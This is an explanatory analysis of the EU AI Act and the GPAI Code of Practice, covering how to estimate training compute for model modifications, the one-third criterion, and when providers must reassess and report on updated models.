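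That inference is doubtful. The original provider didn't make the change, may not know about it, and has no right under the Act to information from the modifier. The guidelines' definition of a lifecycle also suggests that the modified version isn't part of the original provider's model. It is at least as plausible that nobody has to document the modification under Chapter V.

Orrick advises providers to protect themselves by contract, for example by requiring customers to report modifications, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. Providers of open-source models have less freedom to do this, because they would lose the open-source exemption if their licence didn't let anyone modify the model freely. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

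Orrick sees an exception for modifiers that market the model under their own name or trademark, which would make them responsible for it. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with the Act's rule on rebranded high-risk systems. This exception is hard to reconcile with the Commission's approach, because companies that release fine-tuned models commonly give them new names. If a new name were enough to make them providers, the one-third criterion would rarely matter.

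The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a series of modifications. If one company trains a model further in four rounds, each using 10% of the original compute, no single round meets the criterion but together they reach 40%. Orrick recommends keeping a running total, because both the Act and the guidelines count compute cumulatively elsewhere. This is the sensible reading, since otherwise a company could avoid the criterion by splitting up its training.

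The guidelines refer to "the original model" but do not specify which model that is when several companies modify one in turn. Suppose a model is trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and three companies then add 1.6 × 10^24, 2.1 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^24 in succession. If each company compares its addition with the compute of the model it received, each share is about 32% and none of them becomes a provider. Yet the final model has used 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than twice the original amount and enough to pass the systemic-risk threshold. If each company compares its addition with the first model instead, the second and third exceed one third.

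## Estimating the compute used in a modification

To apply the one-third criterion, a company needs to know how much compute its modification used and how much the original developer used to train the model. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines explains how to estimate both. Ordinary fine-tuning uses so little compute that a rough calculation is enough. Extensive further training is harder to classify because the result can depend on which operations the company counts.

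### Two definitions of training compute

The Commission defines training compute in paragraph 118. (The one-third criterion sends readers to paragraph 115 instead, which is about enforcement dates.) The definition depends on the class of model:

- For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", meaning the changes that training makes to the weights.
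- For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute. As a general rule, this covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Companies also use this definition to check whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission gives examples of what to include and exclude. It wrote the exclusions for cumulative compute, but they presumably also apply to the narrower definition.

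| Compute spent on | Ordinary model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes that change the weights | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Probably doesn't count | Counts |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or builds on | Unclear | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
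| Evaluations and red-teaming | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training reward models, which score outputs during training | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

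The choice of definition can change the outcome. Suppose a company modifies an ordinary model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and another 1 × 10^24 to train the model on that data. Under the narrower definition, the modification's compute is 12.5% of the original model's. But the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the systemic-risk presumption. If the company also had to use cumulative compute to calculate the share, it would be 37.5%. The annex doesn't specify whether the definition depends on the class of the original model or the modified one.

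### Synthetic data, experiments and merged weights

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the cumulative total includes the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. If an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards all the data, none of that compute counts. A developer that keeps even a few samples from a poor batch may therefore have to add the compute for the whole batch. A developer that publishes the dataset can leave out the compute used to generate it, since the Commission accepts that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

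Excluding research and failed experiments removes a lot of compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These are shares of money, not FLOP, and the remainder includes some synthetic data generation that would count. Even so, a company that estimated its training compute from its whole computing bill would probably get a figure several times too high.

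The Commission explains how to calculate a merged model's cumulative training compute, but not how much of that compute counts as part of the modification. Suppose a company averages the weights of two models that each took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The averaging takes almost no compute, but the merged model has a cumulative total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The modification's compute is 100% of the first model's if the second model's training counts, and close to zero if only the averaging does. Including the second model's training fits the general rule better, because that training contributed to the merged model's capabilities.

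### Estimating from hardware use

A company that has records of its GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) can use the hardware formula:

C = N × L × H × U

- **C** is the training compute in FLOP.
- **N** is the number of GPUs or other chips.
- **L** is how long they ran, in seconds.
- **H** is the theoretical peak performance of each chip, in FLOP per second.
- **U** is the average utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips achieved.

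If the number of chips changed during training, the company calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. If it used several types of chip, H is a weighted average. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

*Glasseek* (2026), a paper about training search agents, describes a small modification that can serve as an example. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, for about 240 GPU-hours, then trained it with reinforcement learning for about 1,536. Assume that they used Nvidia H100 chips, with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 50% utilisation. The Commission used both figures in one of its own examples. The formula gives:

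1,776 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a tenth of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fallback threshold for ordinary models of unknown training compute.

Utilisation is the weak point of this method. Denain and Wu, who write for the research institute Epoch AI, assume 15–35% for pre-training and fine-tuning but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text. (Their appendix gives 1–10%.) In the example, the reinforcement learning stage comes to 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP at 50% utilisation and a tenth of that at 5%. A company should therefore measure its own utilisation rather than use the Commission's 50%. It should measure the share of peak performance that its chips achieved. Monitoring software often reports the share of time that a chip was busy instead, which can be much higher.

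### Estimating from model size and data

The other method counts operations directly. In general, the company multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each full pass. For large dense transformers, the Commission accepts a simpler approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A dense transformer, a common type of language model, uses all its parameters for every token. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and about four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights.

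Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If another company fine-tunes all the model's parameters on 10 billion tokens, it uses 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.07% of the original compute. The table shows how much more data it would need to reach one third of the original compute. The last column converts the compute into time on H100 chips at 50% utilisation.

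| Tokens used in the modification | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 4.2 × 10^21 | 0.07% | 2,400 |
| 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 0.7% | 24,000 |
| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 | 6.7% | 240,000 |
| 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 33.3% | 1.2 million |

D includes repeated tokens, so training three times on the same 10 billion tokens gives a D of 30 billion. One model in the annex was trained on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion.

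The formula needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Training it on one trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP if P is the number of active parameters, but using the total would give 6.2 × 10^24. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses active parameters, which better reflects the work the chips do. The choice doesn't affect the modification's share of the original model's compute if a company counts parameters the same way for both, but it matters a great deal for the fixed thresholds.

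The formula also underestimates compute for very long inputs, because it ignores the compute needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the input. The Commission considers this omission safe if a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Almost every general-purpose model meets this condition, since these models have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, and a twelfth of even a million tokens is only about 83,000. The Commission probably meant the width of the model's layers, which is typically in the thousands, rather than its number of parameters. A company that trains on very long documents would do better to estimate compute from its hardware records.

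### What the 30% margin means for the result

Companies may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. When they calculate a share by dividing one estimate by another, the margin applies to both estimates, and the errors can add up.

Suppose a company estimates that the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and its own modification took 1.89 × 10^24, which is 30%. With the permitted errors, the true share could be as low as 16% or as high as 56%:

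- **Lowest:** (0.7 × 1.89) / (1.3 × 6.3) ≈ 16%
- **Highest:** (1.3 × 1.89) / (0.7 × 6.3) ≈ 56%

If the estimated share is between about 18% and 62%, the true share could therefore be on the other side of one third. This range narrows to about 26% to 48% if the original developer has published an exact compute figure. Errors can also cancel out if a company uses the same wrong parameter count in both calculations. They are more likely to add up if it estimates the modification's compute from hardware records and the original model's compute from published details.

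The guidelines don't explain how to treat a result in the uncertain range. A notification to the Commission has to contain the estimate itself, so the best estimate presumably determines the outcome. A company might also exploit the margin by reporting the lowest figure it allows. If the company believed that its modification took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 41% of the original model's compute, it could report 2.0 × 10^24, or 32%, because the first figure is within 30% of the second. The Commission would be unlikely to accept this, since it introduced the margin because precise estimates can be difficult.

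### Trial outputs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The annex doesn't mention these attempts, although generating them can take more compute than adjusting the weights.

For models with systemic risk, they almost certainly count, because they contribute to the model's capabilities and resemble private synthetic data. For other models, the company has to decide whether generating them contributes "directly" to parameter updates.

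The best argument for excluding the compute used to generate the model's attempts is that the Commission treats synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute. If producing training data were already a direct contribution, the two definitions would hardly differ. The argument for including that compute is that the model learns from its own attempts, so there would be no update without them. Low-scoring attempts often contribute too, by showing the model what to avoid.

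A strict reading that counts only backward passes as direct contributions is also hard to defend, because some training methods don't use them. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes methods that change a model's weights using only forward passes. They test many altered versions of the model and use the results to choose new weights. Under the strict reading, the compute used in this training would be counted as zero.

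Counting the compute used to generate outputs increases the total modestly if the model trains on everything it generates. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, for a total of eight. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also uses eight. The increase is much larger if the developer discards most attempts. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), the compute used to generate outputs grows in proportion to the number of attempts needed to obtain a correct output.

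Return to the 70-billion-parameter model, and suppose a company trains it on 1.5 trillion tokens of successful attempts, after generating ten times as many and discarding the rest. The share depends on what it counts:

| What the company counts | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 6.3 × 10^23 | 10% |
| Training, and generating the attempts it used | 8.4 × 10^23 | 13% |
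| Training, and generating all attempts | 2.7 × 10^24 | 43% |

The middle row seems the most sensible reading for ordinary models, because it includes the outputs used for each update without treating discarded ones as direct contributions. The Commission hasn't confirmed this reading. A company should calculate all three figures and, if they fall on different sides of the one-third threshold, ask the AI Office which one to use.

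### Other models that take part in training

Reinforcement learning often involves further models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* includes a reference model, which is used to stop the trained model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This raises the compute to about ten operations per parameter for each generated token. *Neural Thickets* estimates 14 operations for an older method, PPO, because PPO also trains a second network to predict scores. Up to six of those 14 operations are used for that network, and the Commission excludes the training of such auxiliary models.

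*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats scoring the model's outputs as a separate part of the compute budget. Scoring takes negligible compute if simple rules check the answers, but substantial compute if another model grades each step of the reasoning. Under the cumulative definition of training compute, running the grader probably counts because it helps to improve the model.

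Distillation raises the same question because, in some methods, the parent model has to process every output the smaller model produces during training. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) includes this processing in its compute estimate. Under that paper's formula, it accounts for roughly two thirds of the total if the parent is ten times the size of the smaller model. Only the parent's own training is excluded from the count, so a company working with a systemic-risk model should probably include this processing.

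### Adapters that train few parameters

Many companies fine-tune a model by adding an adapter, a small set of new parameters, and leaving the original weights unchanged. This saves memory and produces a small file, but it saves much less compute than you would expect from the number of new parameters. Every training example still has to pass through the whole model, and gradients have to pass back through it to reach the adapter.

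Suppose a company adds an adapter with 200 million parameters to the 70-billion-parameter model and trains it on 10 billion tokens. If it uses only the adapter's parameters for P, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The actual compute is about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 200 times higher. This is a third less than full fine-tuning would use, because the company doesn't have to calculate changes to the original weights. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* likewise counts the compute used by the unchanged part of the model.

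The annex doesn't mention adapters, but the larger figure fits it better because P in the Commission's formula is the total number of parameters, and updating the adapter requires computation in the unchanged layers. In this example, adapter training would need about 7.5 trillion tokens to reach one third of the original compute, so the ambiguity rarely affects the result.

### How much compute post-training uses in practice

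According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most large language models until recently used about 1% as much compute in post-training as in pre-training, which is far below a third. This began to change around September 2024, when developers found ways to improve models' reasoning through much more post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, but it expected such growth to slow within a year or so.

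Estimates for individual models vary widely. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of its base model's pre-training compute, with considerable uncertainty. DeepSeek made both models, so the one-third criterion wouldn't apply. Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Nvidia built on a model from Meta, is a closer example of a downstream modification. Its reinforcement learning took about 140,000 H100-hours, or 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the pre-training compute. Those figures imply utilisation of about 20%. At the Commission's figure of 50%, the same hours would give 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

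Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own Composer models for it, has reported the highest shares. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. Composer 2 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That makes Cursor's own training about 300% of the original compute, nine times the threshold. Composer 2.5 has the same base, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that additional training made up 85% of the total compute, or about 570% of the original.

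In July 2025, the Commission thought that few modifications might meet the criterion. According to Cursor's figures, at least two now do. Cursor's legal position also depends on other conditions, such as whether a model specialised for coding is still general-purpose.

These are a company's own round numbers, and they may refer to GPU time or cost instead of FLOP. If they refer to GPU time, low utilisation during reinforcement learning would reduce the shares considerably. If Cursor's chips ran at 5% utilisation and Moonshot's at 35%, the extremes of the ranges in Denain and Wu's main text, Composer 2's share would fall from 300% to about 43%. If all the additional training were also reinforcement learning and generating trial outputs didn't count, the share would fall further, to about 32%, just below the threshold. Composer 2.5's share would still be about 61%.

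## When a provider must reassess its own updated model

A model legally remains the same model after its own provider updates it, but the provider has to work out whether its existing risk assessment still fits. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* sets out how a Signatory should do this if its model has systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues were the independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter.

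A Signatory runs quick tests throughout the model's life. It carries out a full assessment before first releasing the model and repeats it whenever it has good reason to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. It also repeats the full assessment of its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

A model can have many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A Signatory assessing systemic risk must consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. A provider therefore can't rely on an old assessment just because the original version is still on sale alongside the updated one.

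### Quick tests at trigger points

Under Measure 1.1, a Signatory must describe and justify its trigger points in its Framework. At each one, it runs lighter-touch evaluations, which don't have to meet the Code's full standards, so it can automate them and run them often. Measure 1.2 suggests six ways to define trigger points, and the table gives an invented example of each.

| Basis | Possible trigger point |
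|---|---|
| Time | Every three months after release |
| Training compute | After each further 2% of the original compute |
| Development stage | At the end of every round of post-training |
| User access | Before opening a limited preview to the public |
| Inference compute (used to produce answers) | Before doubling the compute allowed for each answer |
| Affordances | Before connecting the model to a tool that runs code |

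The Code sets no figures of its own for trigger points, so a provider could space them so far apart that several updates passed between them untested. The main safeguard is that trigger points must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office can check the provider's reasoning, because it receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of the provider approving it. To challenge the trigger points, however, the Office would have to argue from the purpose of the tests, since there is no minimum frequency to enforce.

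Between trigger points, the provider monitors how the model behaves in use. Measure 3.5 lists possible methods, including collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, and checking public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If the provider sells its own products built on the model, it must monitor the model in those products too. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained to Signatories how analysing real use can supplement tests done before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

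If the quick tests, the monitoring or reports of serious incidents raise concerns, the provider must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one. The Code doesn't specify a test score that makes a full assessment compulsory.

In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

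### Conditions that the provider writes down before release

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. The provider therefore has to commit to these conditions before release, when it doesn't yet know which changes it will want to make.

A listed condition might be a test score. Suppose a provider considers a model unacceptably dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and keeps a safety margin of 15 percentage points. A model that completes 30% is acceptable, and the provider can list any score above 45% as a condition that would end the justification. The justification would still hold after an update that raises the score to 35%, but not after one that raises it to 50%.

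The Code requires a safety margin partly because a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment. The margin must also allow for tests that miss some of what the model can do, and for people bypassing its safeguards. A provider that leaves a wide margin can make small changes without redoing the assessment each time.

A provider would gain little by listing only a few vague conditions, because leaving out an obvious condition would breach Measure 7.2, and the other grounds for updating the report apply whatever the list contains.

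Measure 7.3(4) adds a development plan. The provider describes in general terms:

- the techniques and resources it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, including other AI models;
- how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones in capabilities and propensities;
- any new or substantially updated safeguards it intends to introduce for them.

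The plan gives the AI Office notice of changes that may need a new assessment, but it doesn't bind the provider, and the Code's recitals allow for plans to change. Listing a change in the plan doesn't excuse the provider from assessing it. Unlike the Act's definition of a substantial modification to an AI system, the Code has no exception for changes foreseen in advance. A provider could test a planned feature early and reuse the results at release if they were still appropriate.

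### Five grounds for updating the Model Report

Under Measure 7.6, the central rule, a Signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The glossary doesn't define "materially". The rule concerns the justification rather than the model, so even a large change might not trigger the duty if it makes the model much safer.

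The Code gives five examples of such grounds. The simplest is that a condition the provider listed in advance has occurred. In the hacking example, this would be a score above 45%.

Another trigger for reassessment is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, meaning what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its tools and setting allow it to do. Samwald and colleagues mention further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute as possible causes. Of these, only post-training changes the weights. A company can connect an unchanged model to a web browser, or let it work on each problem for ten times as long, without using any training compute. The Code's appendix also counts how a provider distributes a model and the level of human oversight among the model's affordances and other sources of risk. Publishing the weights of a model that customers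 could previously use only through an API would therefore be a change to assess.

The provider must also consider material changes in how people use the model or build it into AI systems. If electricity companies start using a model designed for office work to help run their networks, an error could do much more damage than before. The provider may not have changed the model itself, and may learn of the new use only through its monitoring.

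Serious incidents and near misses can also be grounds for reassessment, even if the model hasn't changed. A near miss is a situation that could have led to a serious incident but didn't. The incident may involve another, similar model, including a competitor's if the provider has reason to think the two are much alike. So if one company's model helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack, other companies with similar models may have to review their own assessments.

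The remaining ground is that the earlier assessment no longer looks reliable. Researchers might show that a laboratory test poorly predicts how a model behaves in real use, or they might develop a much better test. Suppose a provider concluded that its model couldn't plan a complicated attack, and a new prompting method later shows that it can. The model hasn't changed, but the provider now knows that the justification was wrong.

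The ground about incidents is the hardest to interpret. The other grounds, except for the conditions the provider chose itself, are limited to material changes or effects. This one has no such limit and refers to serious incidents or near misses that "have occurred". Read literally, it might require a new report after every near miss involving any similar model.

The Commission has published a legal analysis of another part of the Code, and its method helps here. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission department that contains the AI Office, interprets Commitment 8 by its wording, its context and its purpose, and also considers proportionality. Applied to Measure 7.6, this method gives mixed results:

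- The wording favours the strict reading, and the context supports it to some extent. Measure 1.3 has a similar list of grounds for reviewing the Framework, but it includes only incidents that are likely to indicate unacceptable risk. The drafters could have limited Measure 7.6 in the same way.
- The purpose favours a narrower reading. A near miss that has no bearing on the justification gives the provider nothing to correct, and a recital makes the amount of scrutiny proportionate to the risk.

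The narrower reading seems better, because the incidents are examples of reasons to doubt the justification. But a provider that relies on that reading should examine every near miss it learns of and record why the justification still holds. Measure 10.1 already requires the provider to keep track of key decisions in its risk assessment and to produce the record if the AI Office asks.

The provider judges for itself whether a change is material, so it matters who in the company makes that judgement. DG CNECT notes that the Framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, one way to show that the company has done this properly is to have risk management supported and monitored by a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development. An executive who wants to release an update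 would then not decide alone whether it needs a new assessment.

### Release dates and reporting deadlines

The time a provider has depends on what made the update to the report necessary.

| What happened | When the full assessment and updated report must be complete |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a deliberate change that triggers an update | Before the release |
| The provider makes such a change but uses it only internally | Within a reasonable time |
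| An incident, new use or new evidence triggers an update | Within a reasonable time of the provider learning of it |
| A periodic report is due for one of its most capable models | At least every six months |

The row on internal use is inferred from the stricter rule, which covers only changes that reach the market. Internal use is still regulated, because Measure 4.2 allows a provider to develop or use a model, inside or outside the company, only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable.

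CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the full process applies before a new release or a "significant update" of an existing model. This is fair if "update" includes changes to the system around the model, because a new tool or a higher limit on inference compute can delay a release just as new weights can.

The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a provider that considers a change material may have to wait a month or more to release it, while one that considers it immaterial can release it at once. This gives companies a reason to interpret "materially" narrowly. They may also combine several changes in one release so that a single assessment covers them all.

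A provider shouldn't be able to avoid reassessment by splitting a large change into small ones. The justification describes the model that the provider last assessed, so the provider has to compare the current model with that one, not with the previous version. If a series of patches raises the hacking score from 30% to 46%, the model has passed the 45% limit, however many patches it took. The guidelines leave it unclear whether separate modifications also add up under the one-third criterion.

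Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of approving it under its internal procedures. It can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the company's justification for proceeding, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, an account of how it decided to proceed, and any information about wider changes in the systemic risk landscape.

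Together, these periods allow the full report to arrive 20 business days after its approval, but they postpone only its delivery. For a deliberate change, the provider must still finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model.

The AI Office doesn't approve updates in advance under this procedure. If a provider approves its report on a Friday and releases the change the following Monday, the AI Office may not see the report until the end of that week. The Code relies on the provider to stop its own release when the risks are unacceptable, and the AI Office reviews the reasoning afterwards.

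### The six-month report

A provider that never considered any change material would never have to update a report under the main rule. The six-month rule limits this possibility by requiring an updated Model Report to the AI Office at least every six months if the model is among the provider's most capable models on the market. Measure 1.2 also requires a full assessment for this report, although the provider can again reuse the parts that are still appropriate.

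The comparison is with the provider's own models. A company's best model is covered even if it is well behind competitors' models, as long as it has systemic risk. An older model that the company has replaced with a much better one probably isn't covered, even if millions of people still use it. The main rule still applies to the older model.

The provider doesn't have to supply the periodic report in any of these cases:

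- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than an already assessed reference model, for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

The exception for unchanged models doesn't contain the word "materially", so on a literal reading, even a small change since the last report makes the next one due. This fits the purpose of the rule, because the provider may have been right to think that each of five small patches was immaterial, and the periodic report makes it examine their combined effect. A provider might reply that the rule can't have been meant to require a full assessment after a patch that corrects a few spelling mistakes. Proportionality supports that view, and the AI Office would have little reason to insist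 on a report in such a case.

The exception for an imminent release means a provider doesn't have to report on a model it is about to surpass. If the new model is late, the report presumably becomes due, although the Code doesn't address delays.

This exception affects companies more if they often release better models. Suppose a company releases its best model on 1 January and a much more capable one on 25 July. The first periodic report would have been due on 1 July, but the exception applies because the new release is less than a month away. After 25 July, the older model is probably no longer among the company's most capable. If the company keeps up this pace, it may never owe a periodic report on any model. The AI Office would still receive a full report on each new model before or at its release, so it would mainly lose information about later changes to older models.

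If a provider updates its report between two periodic dates, the six-month period probably restarts, because the AI Office then has an updated report. A provider that substantially changes its best model every few months would meet the periodic duty without doing anything extra.

Each updated report must include current versions of everything in the original, along with a log of what changed and why. This includes the model specification, which describes how the provider intends the model to behave. GovAI's policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already write such documents. The specification includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. The AI Office can therefore see changes to those instructions even when the provider didn't think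 the changes alone required an update. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

### How the six-month rule developed

The final Code followed drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). During the drafting, industry objected to an expectation that providers would report every six months on whether their risk procedures were adequate and whether they had followed them. It argued that a fixed interval has nothing to do with risk, and that the work would take safety engineers and researchers away from their jobs to produce redundant documents. Industry wanted companies to update their Model Reports when there was a major change in a model's risk profile.

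The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) explains that the chairs sharpened the reporting commitments instead of including key performance indicators, which would have measured compliance against set targets. This made the content and timing of the reports more important, since the AI Office would have no separate indicators to rely on.

Industry got part of what it asked for in the final text. The review of adequacy and adherence is now the Framework assessment in Measure 1.3, due every 12 months, or sooner if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or its adherence to it. For the Model Report, the main rule in Measure 7.6 is close to industry's proposal because it depends on changes that affect the risk. The six-month interval remains only for each provider's most capable models. The Code doesn't explain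 these choices, so it isn't clear how much the objection influenced them.

The objection is weakest when a model has not changed, because its provider then has no periodic report to write. The exception for similarly safe models also removes the duty where the added risk is small. The objection still partly holds for a model that has changed only slightly, because its provider must then report on schedule even though the risk might not warrant it.

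There is still a good argument for keeping the interval, because a purely risk-based duty begins only when the provider notices that the risk has changed, and a provider that isn't looking may not notice. Providers can also reuse earlier work, so a report on a slightly changed model takes less work than the first one. The strength of this argument depends partly on how many companies the rule covers. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. Periodic reports are much easier to justify for a dozen leading companies than for every company above a fixed compute threshold.

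The chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to publish guidance in the meantime. Guidance on what counts as a material change would help providers most, because many of the duties depend on it.

### One model over a year

Suppose a provider releases a model on 11 January 2027. It must have approved its Framework by 28 December 2026, two weeks before the release, or within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, whichever is sooner. It completes a full assessment and gives the AI Office the Model Report by the day of release.

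The report uses the hacking figures from the earlier example. The model completes 30% of the tasks, and a score above 45% would end the justification. The provider lists two other changes that would also end it, which are giving the model tools that can act on outside computers and the spread of a reliable method for getting round its safeguards. In its development plan, the provider says it hopes to add agent tools in the spring so that the model can carry out long tasks by itself.

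On 15 February, the provider releases a minor patch that corrects mistakes in translations and date formats through a short round of post-training. The end of a round of post-training is one of the provider's trigger points, so it ran its automated tests before the release. The hacking score was 31%, and the model refused dangerous requests as often as before. The provider records why it considers the change immaterial and leaves the Model Report as it is.

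The agent tools, by contrast, need a full assessment, although they involve no training. The provider's quick tests give a score of 43%, which is within the limit. But the tools can act on outside computers, and the provider listed this as a condition that would end the justification. It begins the full assessment on 1 March. More thorough testing gives a score of 52%, so the provider can't release the tools as planned. It confines them to a closed environment with no internet access, and the new version scores 40%. The provider finds the remaining risks acceptable and approves the updated report on Friday 9 April.

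The provider releases the agent tools on Monday 12 April. It must give the AI Office access to the report by Friday 16 April and does so on 15 April. If this restarts the six-month period, the next periodic report is due by 15 October. Without the agent tools, it would have been due in July, because the February patch had changed the model slightly.

The provider releases two more small patches in the summer. It plans to launch a more capable model in December, which is too late for the exception in October, so it carries out another full assessment. The patches made the model better at programming, so the provider repeats the hacking tests, and the model scores 42%. The provider reuses its April analysis of biological weapons risks because nothing relevant to them has changed. The report it submits on 15 October includes a log of the patches and a plan for the next six months.

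On 8 November, the provider learns that attackers have used the model in a serious breach of a company's computer network. It has five days to send the AI Office an initial incident report. The model has not changed since October, but the attackers got round its safeguards with a method that others are now copying. This is another of the conditions the provider listed in January, so it must carry out a new full assessment and update the Model Report within a reasonable time.

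The provider can probably install a stronger filter before it finishes that assessment. The filter is a deliberate change, but the incident triggered the update, so the rule about completing the assessment before release doesn't seem to apply. If it did, the provider would have to leave a known weakness open for weeks. If the filter doesn't make the risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to take further steps, such as restricting access to the agent tools or withdrawing the model.

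The provider's annual Framework assessment is due by 11 January 2028. The breach may make it due sooner, because an incident that probably indicates unacceptable risk is also a ground for reviewing the Framework. The provider would then have to examine whether its trigger points and quick tests were good enough, as well as whether the model was safe.

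## What a fresh evaluation involves and when it can be reduced

When an update needs a full assessment, the provider has to evaluate the model to the standard in Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the Code. The quick tests it runs at its trigger points aren't enough. A full evaluation can take weeks and usually involves outside experts. The provider can do less if parts of its earlier assessment still apply, or if the updated model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe.

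### The risks that every full assessment covers

Samwald and colleagues specify four systemic risks that a Signatory must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents involving such materials much easier to cause or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
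- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

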